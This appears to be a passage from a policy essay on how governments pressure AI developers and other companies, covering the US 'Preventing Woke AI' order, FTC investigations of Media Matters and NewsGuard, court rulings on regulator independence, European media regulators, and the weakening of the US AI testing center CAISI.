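A government can also pressure companies through what it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars it from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

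The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Its definition of DEI is much broader and covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor must pay for removing the system.

The White House budget office, which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Russell Vought, who heads the office, restated the two principles in a memorandum usually cited as M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), but left out the words "such as DEI".

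Every vendor must give the agency its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about:

- training steps that affect how factual the answers are
- system prompts, especially for questions with contradictory or disputed evidence
- the kinds of output that safety filters block
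- the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- any change the developer made to comply with a law other than a US federal one

That last item covers the EU's AI Act and California's laws, so the government can learn which companies adjusted a model to suit regulators the government disagrees with. Agencies should avoid asking for model weights. They must treat the disclosure terms as material to payment, which makes it easier to end a contract. The rules exempt national security systems, although the memorandum encourages agencies to apply them there too. The rules lapse after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

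Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Two weeks later, Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, found little sign of enforcement. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the big developers already had contracts. Vendors assess their own models, and user complaints usually go to the vendor. The administration was also expanding its use of Grok, despite a warning from civil society groups, including Hickok's organization, that the chatbot's "white genocide" claims and Holocaust denial broke the order. Politicized enforcement and general laxity would explain the leniency toward Grok equally well, since Hickok describes no penalties against any other vendor either.

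The best defense of the policy is that a government may choose what it buys. When an agency's chatbot answers a citizen, the agency is speaking for itself, so the ban on viewpoint discrimination does not apply. Few people would object if an agency rejected a chatbot that praised one party. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. It lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, so a company can keep a slant if it is open about it. The memorandum is even milder, because it mostly requires paperwork that large developers already produce.

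Critics object that the terms are vague. Officials have no agreed test for an "ideological dogma", and whether systemic racism explains a given difference in income is partly a question for research. Under the order, a model that discusses systemic racism might be stating evidence or promoting DEI, depending on who reads the answer. The memorandum uses milder wording but does not repeal the order. A later president could also keep the order's wording and replace only the example after "such as" with climate policy or gun rights.

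The policy could also affect people who never use a government chatbot, because the order concerns how a model was "developed" and companies usually train one model for all their customers. A vendor could give the government a separate system prompt, which the memorandum allows, but changing the shared model may be simpler. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required health charities to adopt an official position against prostitution to receive federal AIDS money, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded program. A developer could make a similar argument if officials used a contract to change its public chatbot.

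The contracts bring in almost nothing. Hickok reports that xAI charged 42 cents per agency for Grok and OpenAI one dollar for its product. The pressure comes from the larger contracts a company hopes to win later and from what the government can do to a company that angers it. Anthropic experienced the latter in 2026, in the Pentagon dispute that Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes. No one has shown that a developer changed a public model because of the order, though outsiders would struggle to detect such a change made in post-training.

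### Investigations as punishment

Investigators can burden a company or group long before they prove anything. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after chatbots put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records on how the companies shaped them.

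A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so a court could not easily find it deceptive. But a company can avoid another letter by training its chatbot to decline requests for such rankings, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Sixteen months earlier, Bailey had been among the lawyers representing Missouri in *Murthy*, where the state argued that federal officials must not pressure technology companies about speech.

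The FTC enforces competition law as well as the Take It Down Act. In May 2025, under its new chair Andrew Ferguson, it opened an investigation into whether Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, had illegally colluded with advertisers. In November 2023 the group had reported that advertisements for major brands were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network, and several companies had stopped advertising there.

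The agency used a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the demand covered all of the group's studies of social media advertising, the data and code needed to repeat them, its budgets and many of its communications. Media Matters sued in June. In August a district judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for the article, and in October a divided appeals panel left the block in place. Two of the three appeals judges noted that the demand did not name any law the group might have broken, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports.

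The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, shortly after a difficult appeal hearing, and the case ended in a settlement on 4 May. Media Matters (2026) called it a "complete and total victory". The FTC promised never to send the group a substantially similar demand and confirmed that the group was not the target of any investigation. By settling, the agency avoided a full appeal ruling that other targets could have relied on. A scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute who had followed the hearing thought the agency would probably have lost.

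NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites and sells the ratings to advertisers, has done less well. Before taking office as chair, Ferguson accused it on X of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. The FTC then demanded its records back to 2018, including the identities of its employees and the outlets it had rated. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten meetings before it sued in February 2026 (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, 2025). NewsGuard's complaint (2026) quotes Ferguson on the agency's "tremendous array of investigative tools" and power to tell publishers, "Do what we say." The FTC replied that NewsGuard had mischaracterized the remarks and that the agency was investigating collusion in digital advertising (Foretek, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*,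 2026).

The larger threat to NewsGuard comes from agreements that other companies made with the FTC. In September 2025 the FTC allowed two advertising giants, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on terms that, according to NewsGuard, effectively stop Omnicom from using its ratings. The Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) records that the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies on 15 April 2026. By the next day the three had settled on similar terms, which bar them from steering clients' money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks. The FTC then withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, saying the settlement had resolved the matter.

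The antitrust theory has some legal basis, since competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone can break antitrust law. According to MediaPost's *FTC*, the FTC alleged that rival advertising agencies had used their trade associations to set a common floor for acceptable websites, and that sites with "so-called 'misinformation'" fell below it. But an order aimed only at collusion would forbid agreements among the agencies and leave each free to use whatever ratings it liked. The actual terms also restrict an agency that acts alone, and they do so based on viewpoints. The pattern resembles the NRA's allegations against Vullo, with advertising agencies in place of insurers.

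The FTC had already withdrawn its demand when a judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing in October 2026 the appeals judges asked its lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger terms had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

In spring 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge an investigation early. An anti-abortion pregnancy center had sued over a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general for its donors' names. The Court held that such a demand causes harm as soon as an official issues it, even if no judge has ordered anyone to comply (Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases). Media Matters promptly cited the ruling in its own favor (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). The ruling concerns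 donor lists, so a company challenging a demand to explain how it tunes a chatbot would have to persuade a court to extend it.

### Remedies

A public log would record the date, topic and request each time an official contacts a company about what its product says. Under *Murthy*, a plaintiff must show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before the platform acted. The plaintiffs in that case obtained thousands of pages of documents and still could not show this. A log would supply the part of this evidence that concerns the government's conduct. It would be more reliable if companies kept one too, because comparing the two would reveal contacts that one side left out.

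Some contacts need to stay secret for a while, such as a warning about a foreign operation, so the law could delay their publication. Logs don't address threats that officials make openly, as Ferguson did on X, or companies that guess what officials want and act before anyone contacts them.

Legislators could also ban off-the-record demands. An official who wanted a company to change content would have to ask in writing and either name the law that requires the change or state that the company may refuse without consequences. This would have forbidden the deal the NRA described between Vullo and Lloyd's. The CISA notes show that officials can work this way. However, a disclaimer offers little protection when it comes from an official who decides on the company's licence, and Vullo's letters to the insurers were already public and courteous. It would be safer to bar licensing staff from raising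 a system's opinions at all and leave warnings about content to an office with no power over the company.

Damages would make officials pay personally, and they avoid part of the standing problem. The justices in *Murthy* observed that a suit for compensation would depend on past injuries, so a plaintiff would not have to predict future ones. But the NRA, which sued in 2018, won no money despite its Supreme Court victory in 2024. When the case went back to the Second Circuit, the court dismissed the remaining claims in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) because Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless existing law clearly forbade what they did. In the judges' view, earlier cases had not clearly forbidden pressure on the business dealings of third parties, as opposed to their speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again on 23 February 2026 (SCOTUSblog,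 *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*), nearly eight years after the NRA sued. The next official to try the same thing will find immunity harder to claim, because the 2024 ruling is now part of existing law.

Federal officials are better protected than Vullo was. A federal statute lets people sue state officials for violating the Constitution, but no equivalent covers federal officials. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to allow damages suits against federal officers for retaliating against speech. The Censorship Accountability Act, which Representative Dan Bishop introduced in 2023, would have created a right to sue. But the threat of personal liability might stop a careful official from telling a platform that a post gives the wrong polling date, so such a law would need to protect honest warnings.

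The Protecting Speech from Government Interference Act would have banned federal employees from using their positions to get lawful speech removed from platforms. The House passed it in March 2023, almost entirely with Republican votes, and the Senate never took it up. The bill responded to the Biden-era complaints and dealt with the removal of posts. An AI version would also have to cover demands that a chatbot say something, since the neutrality order and the Missouri letters concern the content of answers. A federal ban on employees' conduct would not bind a state attorney general like Bailey. A rule against informal requests would not reach the advertising settlements, which are formal, public documents that the agencies agreed to sign.

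## Who appoints, dismisses and funds the regulator

A president who can fire a regulator has less need to pressure companies directly. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Two months later the commission, by then all Republican, opened an investigation of Media Matters. The two Democrats would probably have lost any vote on it, but they would have seen the file and could have objected in public.

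Legislatures have long tried to prevent this by writing independence into a regulator's statute. This legal independence can differ from how free the regulator is in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* traces the concept of legal independence to research on central banks.

### The parts of legal independence

- Appointment rules make several people agree on the leaders, so that no single politician can fill the regulator with allies. The US president nominates FTC commissioners and the Senate confirms them. The rule does little when one party controls both.
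- Fixed terms let a regulator outlast the politician who chose it, and staggered terms stop one government from replacing everyone at once. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14 years each, so a one-term president normally fills two seats. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven years, so the same president would fill about three, which is already a majority. Renewable terms weaken the protection. The political scientists Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found that when European governments replaced a regulator's chief for political reasons, they usually just declined to reappoint them.
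- Party balance guarantees that someone inside can dissent. No more than three FTC commissioners may belong to one party.
- For-cause protection stops a politician from firing a regulator over a decision. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."
- A budget of its own stops politicians from starving a regulator that annoys them. The Federal Reserve sets its budget without Congress. Most other regulators with their own income collect fees from the companies they oversee, which can make them depend on the industry instead.
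- Freedom from instructions stops a minister from deciding individual cases. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German states could not supervise their own data protection authorities, because even the risk of political influence was enough to compromise them.

A gap in the rules on appointment, dismissal or funding can undo the protection the others provide. If the head of the Model Safety Office cannot be fired but the minister sets the budget, the minister can still cut funding for the staff who examine licence applications.

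### Trump v. Slaughter

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal without cause. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commission's two Democrats, telling her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Six justices held that Congress could not require him to have cause for removing her.

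Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president. Because the president cannot carry out the laws alone, subordinates use the president's power, and the president must be able to fire them to hold them accountable. By Roberts's account, the First Congress accepted this in 1789 and the Court confirmed it in 1926. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had made an exception for the FTC because its work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts argued that the commission's powers to write binding rules, judge companies in its own proceedings and sue in federal court are all executive.

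Roberts also argued that independence moves political influence from the president to Congress and leaves voters unsure whom to blame. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch illustrated the point with William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman who owed the job largely to party loyalty and had close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Franklin Roosevelt fired him soon after winning the presidency, but the Court ruled that the dismissal violated his for-cause protection.

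Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and presidents had been creating protected commissions since 1887. She argued that some decisions should not depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor" by those in office. Humphrey's case shows that a commission can have a bad member, but that does not refute her argument, because the safeguard she defended is that several members with different loyalties have to decide together.

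The statutory limit of three commissioners per party remains, but it is now a weak safeguard because a president can fire the opposing members and leave their seats empty. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that only Republicans remained at the FTC. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the dissenters' list of other agencies whose heads a president might now fire includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which some people propose as a model for licensing AI. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court did not go that far, and the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that it left open what happens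 to lower-ranking officials and to the agencies' past decisions.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, five justices let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while she fought her dismissal. In August 2025 the head of another federal agency had accused her on social media of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the central bank, an accusation she denied. Days later Trump announced that he was firing her "for cause".

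In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the president alone decides what counts as cause. Roberts answered that courts can review the president's reason, which must show that the governor is unfit for the job, not just that the president wants a "more congenial" replacement. The seriousness of the misconduct and its connection to the governor's duties both matter. Otherwise, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted. The Court decided the case on the narrower ground that Cook had received no proper notice, explanation of the evidence or chance to respond. It did not decide whether the accusation was true or would justify firing her.

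Roberts justified the different treatment on historical grounds. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and private shareholders chose most or all of their directors. He wrote that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition because the founders knew that even a suspicion of political control over money could do damage.

Four justices dissented. Justice Clarence Thomas would have applied *Slaughter* to the Federal Reserve too, if the Court had to reach the question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The rulings are hard to reconcile because the Federal Reserve also writes rules for banks and penalizes them, much as the FTC does with other companies. The same analysis suggests that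 courts may look for a founding-era precedent when another agency claims an exception. An AI regulator would probably struggle to meet that test, because no eighteenth-century body resembles one.

The *Cook* ruling is still useful in countries outside the United States whose constitutions allow for-cause protection. It shows how an official can get around that protection by searching for a personal scandal. A law can counter this by defining cause, requiring written evidence and time to reply, and letting a court keep the regulator in office until it rules.

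### What Congress can still build

Any federal body that licenses AI models, writes binding rules for developers or fines them would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*, so the president could remove its leaders at will even if the statute restricted removal. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, never had protection from removal.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other options, including forbidding a commission to act without a quorum (a minimum number of members) or requiring a supermajority vote. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to refuse a licence, and no party could hold more than three seats, a refusal would need support from both parties. A president could still fire the opposition members, but the commission could not then refuse a licence until the Senate confirmed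 replacements.

Such rules let a president stop an agency from acting, so the law has to say what happens while it cannot act. If a developer needs approval to release a model, a commission that cannot act blocks everyone, including Larch. If the developer may go ahead when the commission hasn't responded within 90 days, a president who dislikes regulation can end it by firing two people. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four of six votes to act, lost its quorum in spring 2025 and could no longer penalize anyone. A law could reduce the harm by making approval by default temporary, or by letting a court decide urgent cases.

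Congress could also separate finding facts from acting on them. The Court left room for bodies whose powers are "investigative and informative" and serve Congress. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), says this may protect legislative-branch agencies. A testing office that reported to Congress could keep its protection from presidential dismissal and publish its results, while an agency under the president handled licences. If the agency then approved a model that the office had found dangerous, the disagreement would be public. The office might have to rely on companies giving it access voluntarily, though, because the Court also said that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate against private parties.

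Congress could also delegate less power. Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would come to control them. Taking power back is hard, since a president would probably veto the attempt and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override. The opponent's-hands test applies directly to an AI law, because whoever wins the next presidential election will hold the power. States have more freedom because *Slaughter* concerns the federal president. California, for example, could still protect the head of a state AI agency from dismissal if its own constitution allowed it.

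### Does independence on paper work?

The best-known evidence comes from central banks. The theory is that politicians gain from low interest rates before an election because low rates briefly create jobs. Businesses and workers learn to expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets inflation without lasting gains in employment. A central banker who does not face election can resist the pressure to lower rates.

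Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks had the most legal independence, averaged inflation of about 3% a year. Spain, New Zealand and Italy, whose central banks were among the least independent, averaged between 7% and 9%. Economic growth showed no clear relation to independence. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, covered 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was higher if governments changed the bank's governor often.

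These are correlations. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s may have wanted both an independent bank and stable prices, in which case the statute did less to keep prices stable. Hanretty and Koop call the research on whether independence improves outcomes inconclusive, and most of that research is about central banks.

In their own study, they examined whether legal independence produces actual independence. They collected the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, in fields such as energy, telecoms, medicines and financial markets. Nobody can observe political interference directly, so they estimated it by combining how often a new chief took over within six months of a change of government with how quickly chiefs turned over in general. After the 2004 election in Greece, for example, the new government replaced the entire board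 of the financial markets regulator.

*Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* develops an index of legal independence from 175 agencies worldwide. The index combines items such as term length, dismissal rules and control of the budget. It leaves out who makes the appointments, because this did not vary consistently with the other items.

Regulators with more legal independence had more actual independence, but the effect was "only modest". An increase of one standard deviation in legal independence raised actual independence by about 0.2, or about a quarter of its standard deviation of 0.82. A similar improvement in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and Britain, had about twice the effect. Actual independence was also greater where more parties or chambers had to agree before a government could act. To make its financial regulator as independent in practice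 as Germany's, Greece would have needed Norway's respect for law as well as one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

Without adjusting for the rule of law and other factors, the correlation between legal and actual independence was almost zero (0.03), so the estimated effect of the statutes depends on whether the researchers chose the right adjustments. The measure also treats long service as a sign of independence. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 chiefs who had served at least 12 years and found no sign of subservience, but a loyalist whose party stays in power would still score as perfectly independent.

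A later study by the same two researchers, *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016), examined the quality of competition authorities' work in 30 countries from 2005 to 2014. It measured quality using star ratings from the trade publication *Global Competition Review*, which surveys people who deal with the authorities. Authorities with more legal independence got better ratings, as did those with more staff and wider powers. Duties to report to parliament or government did not improve ratings, although the researchers had expected them to.

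Most of the people surveyed are lawyers and economists, many of whom represent the regulated companies, so they might rate a lenient authority highly, which makes the ratings weaker evidence about capture. The ratings also don't always rise with legal independence. Germany's Federal Cartel Office earned up to five stars with one of the lower scores for legal independence, and the FTC earned as many with one of the higher scores.

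The central bank findings apply only partly to AI. All kinds of regulators face the temptation the theory describes. For example, a minister who promised strict testing may want to relax it for a developer that is about to open a factory. But a central bank mostly sets one interest rate for everyone, so it has little chance to punish a critic, and anyone can check its success against published prices. An AI regulator makes decisions about named companies, there is no agreed measure of safety, and the public may not learn of its mistakes for years. Independence therefore removes one source of pressure on an AI regulator but does not provide the outside check that inflation figures provide for a central bank. The studies of competition authorities are closer to AI because those bodies also rule on individual companies, but none of this research measured whether independent regulators treat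 a government's critics fairly.

### When insulation protects a captured regulator

Governments also insulate regulators out of self-interest. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) proposed two motives for Western European governments to give agencies independence. One is to make long-term promises believable, and the other is fear that a rival coalition will win the next election and reverse the policy. A government with the second motive wants its appointees to stay after it leaves office.

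Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and passed new media laws. The laws replaced the broadcasting regulator with a Media Council, whose members serve nine years and cannot be dismissed for their decisions. Parliament elects them by a two-thirds vote. In most parliaments that would force the government to bargain with the opposition, but Fidesz had enough votes to fill every seat on the council alone, and it did.

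In 2021 Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, lost its Budapest frequency after the council refused to renew its licence because of late paperwork. The European Commission sued Hungary, arguing that the refusal was disproportionate and discriminatory. The case resembles Larch's missing signature, except that this regulator had all the formal protections a designer could ask for.

Fidesz also timed the appointments. The head of the media authority, who chairs the council, resigned in autumn 2021, about a year early and a few months before an election. Orbán's chosen successor got a nine-year term. Parliament had given the other members new terms in 2019. The government that took office after the April 2026 election therefore inherited a council whose members could stay until 2028 and whose chair could stay until 2030, and only a two-thirds majority could change the rules.

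Orbán's government abolished the office of the data protection commissioner, cutting short the six-year term of an incumbent it had not appointed. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that ending the term early broke EU law, but by then the term would have been almost over.

Poland divides the choice more widely. The lower house picks two of the five members of the National Broadcasting Council, the Senate one and the president two, all for six years. In 2022 the Law and Justice party controlled the lower house and had an ally as president, so its side chose four. The opposition held the Senate and chose the fifth. That gave the council one dissenter, but its chair, Maciej Świrski, still fined the private broadcaster TVN 550,000 złoty (about $140,000) over a documentary critical of a Law and Justice politician.

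Law and Justice lost power in December 2023, but its appointees had terms until 2028. Świrski withheld licence-fee money from public television and radio after the new government changed their management. The council's term ends early if both chambers of parliament reject its annual report and the president agrees, but the presidency stayed with Law and Justice's allies. In July 2025 the lower house voted to put Świrski on trial before a special tribunal, and the vote suspended him from office. The other members then replaced him as chair with another Law and Justice appointee.

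Poland's new government had moved faster against public television. In 2016 Law and Justice had created another council to appoint the broadcasters' managers, and the party still controlled it. In December 2023 the culture minister bypassed the council and used company law to dismiss the managers. Police guarded the buildings, a news channel went off the air, and courts disagreed about whether the dismissals were legal. Even some critics of the old broadcasters objected to the method. A later government could cite it as a precedent for removing any regulator it considers captured.

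Both countries gave long terms to people one side had chosen. Staggered terms would have helped, because the new Polish majority could have filled a seat or two soon after winning. Reserving some seats for the opposition would also have helped, though a party with two-thirds of parliament can usually repeal either rule. Long terms are safest when several rivals make the first appointments, and most dangerous when one party passes the law and fills the seats in the same year. Supporters of a new AI regulator could give its first members short terms of different lengths, so that the next government can also appoint members.

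### The European Commission and Ofcom

The EU gave its strongest powers over platforms and AI models to the European Commission, a political body that also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade deals. The Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the most capable AI models under the AI Act. The DSA requires the national authorities that enforce the rest of the law to be completely independent, but it does not create a separate regulator for the Commission's share. Britain gave the job of enforcing its online safety law to Ofcom, a regulator at arm's length from ministers.

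| | European Commission | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | Each national government nominates one commissioner, and the European Parliament approves the team | A minister appoints the chair and the other non-executive members |
| Early removal | The Commission's president can demand a resignation, and Parliament can dismiss the whole team | A minister can remove a non-executive member only on grounds such as misconduct or a conflict of interest |
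| Money | The EU budget, plus a yearly fee from the largest platforms | Mostly fees from regulated companies |
| Instructions | The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take them from governments | A minister can set strategic priorities and, in exceptional cases, order changes to a draft code |

The weakness of the EU's arrangement became visible on 12 August 2024, a few hours before Elon Musk was due to interview Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, live on X. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for enforcing the DSA, published a letter to Musk. In it he reminded Musk that the Commission was already investigating X, linked the broadcast to the risk of spreading harmful content in Europe, and warned that the Commission could use all its tools, including interim measures.

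Several of the factors US courts use to identify coercion were present, since Breton had authority over the company and mentioned bad consequences. The law's vague categories made the threat plausible, because almost any interview with a presidential candidate could affect "civic discourse". Musk answered with an insulting meme, and the interview went ahead.

The Commission disowned the letter the next day. A spokesperson said Breton had not agreed its timing or wording with the president, Ursula von der Leyen, or with the other commissioners. His colleagues thus acted as a check, but only after the interview, and no rule had required Breton to ask anyone before writing. Breton resigned in September 2024 and accused von der Leyen of pressing France to replace him, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to his resignation. In December 2025 the US government barred Breton from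 entering the country, and officials cited the letter as an example of European censorship.

The opposite danger is leniency. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission had delayed its decision on X during trade talks with the United States. The Commission has said it keeps enforcement separate from trade, and it fined X that December. A regulator with no responsibility for trade would have less reason to delay such a decision and less need to defend itself against suspicion that it had.

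Ofcom also wrote to platforms in August 2024, after false claims online had helped set off riots in English towns. Its open letter urged all of them to act before their new legal duties took effect. This was informal pressure too, from a regulator that could later fine the recipients, but the risk of viewpoint control was smaller because the letter did not single out any politician or broadcast.

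Ofcom's independence has limits. In 2021 ministers wanted Paul Dacre, a former editor of the conservative *Daily Mail*, as its chair. An interview panel found him unsuitable, and the government restarted the competition so that he could apply again. He withdrew, and the job went to Michael Grade, a Conservative member of the House of Lords. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualized images of real women, ministers publicly pressed Ofcom to act within days. It opened an investigation of X that month. The images were a proper subject for a safety regulator, so the pressure may have changed only how quickly Ofcom acted. An EU commissioner could have asked the investigating staff directly, because they work for the Commission.

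The EU could narrow the gap without a new agency by barring commissioners from contacting a company under investigation about particular content and leaving such letters to career staff, who would have to publish them. Moving enforcement to a separate body would go further, but EU courts limit how much discretion the Commission can hand to agencies not mentioned in the treaties, and a new body would need the protections against one-party control that Hungary's council lacked.

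## The US government's AI testing center and the bills to replace it

CAISI, the US government's main tester of AI models, has never had any of the legal protections a designer might want, whereas Hungary's Media Council had almost all of them. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, the Commerce Department can replace its director at any time, and AI companies give it their models voluntarily. Its history since 2023 shows what officials can do to an evaluator that has no legal protection.

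### Three years without a statute

The Commerce Department set up the center in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but its testing continued much as before. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of the renaming that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

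In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the center, and then dropped him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in four days after he started. Mitchell, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, reports that the department changed its mind while he was still going through the hiring process. The department did not have to give a reason, and an official said only that it had chosen another direction. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". There was also a legitimate reason to hesitate, since Burns would have been testing a former employer's models alongside its rivals'. A published conflict-of-interest rule could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic,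 and it would have let outsiders tell whether an objection to him came from concern about industry capture or from a grudge.

The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials told the center to stop publishing its evaluations. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Mitchell 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). By November the center had been renamed CAISSI (the "SI" stands for "super intelligence") and still had no permanent head, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff now had instructions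 to report informally to a White House office.

The center's weakness was clearest when the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on them because of their hacking abilities, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. The center's staff seem to have tested the technology only days before it went offline, but the test results seem to have counted for little. According to Transformer, the outcome came from a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks.

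Anthropic said during the dispute that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center was under orders not to publish its own account, so Anthropic could choose which of the center's views the public heard.

### The case for secrecy and the objections to it

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the administration's reasons for the June order. Officials worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and they wanted public reports to pause while agencies carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The executive order directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a "classified benchmarking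 process" for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Companies may volunteer to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

This reasoning has some merit. If a public report shows that one model is unusually good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, attackers learn which model to use. The NSA also has expertise that a small office in a standards agency can't match.

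Members of both parties objected anyway. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help other researchers and that American businesses had learned of security flaws in the Chinese model DeepSeek from the center's tests. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick in an August letter for the specific justification for removing the center's leaders, deleting the agreements and blocking the reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had also called for a stronger CAISI.

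The security argument is a poor explanation for what stayed secret. Khanna cited reports that CAISI had dropped its findings on propaganda from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although those findings would be useless to a hacker. Yet in July NIST published on its website a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, the most sensitive subject. It found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials could reasonably defend publishing the assessment by saying that anyone could download Kimi K3, so defenders needed the warning. But that reasoning supports judging each report separately, and the June order applied to all of them.

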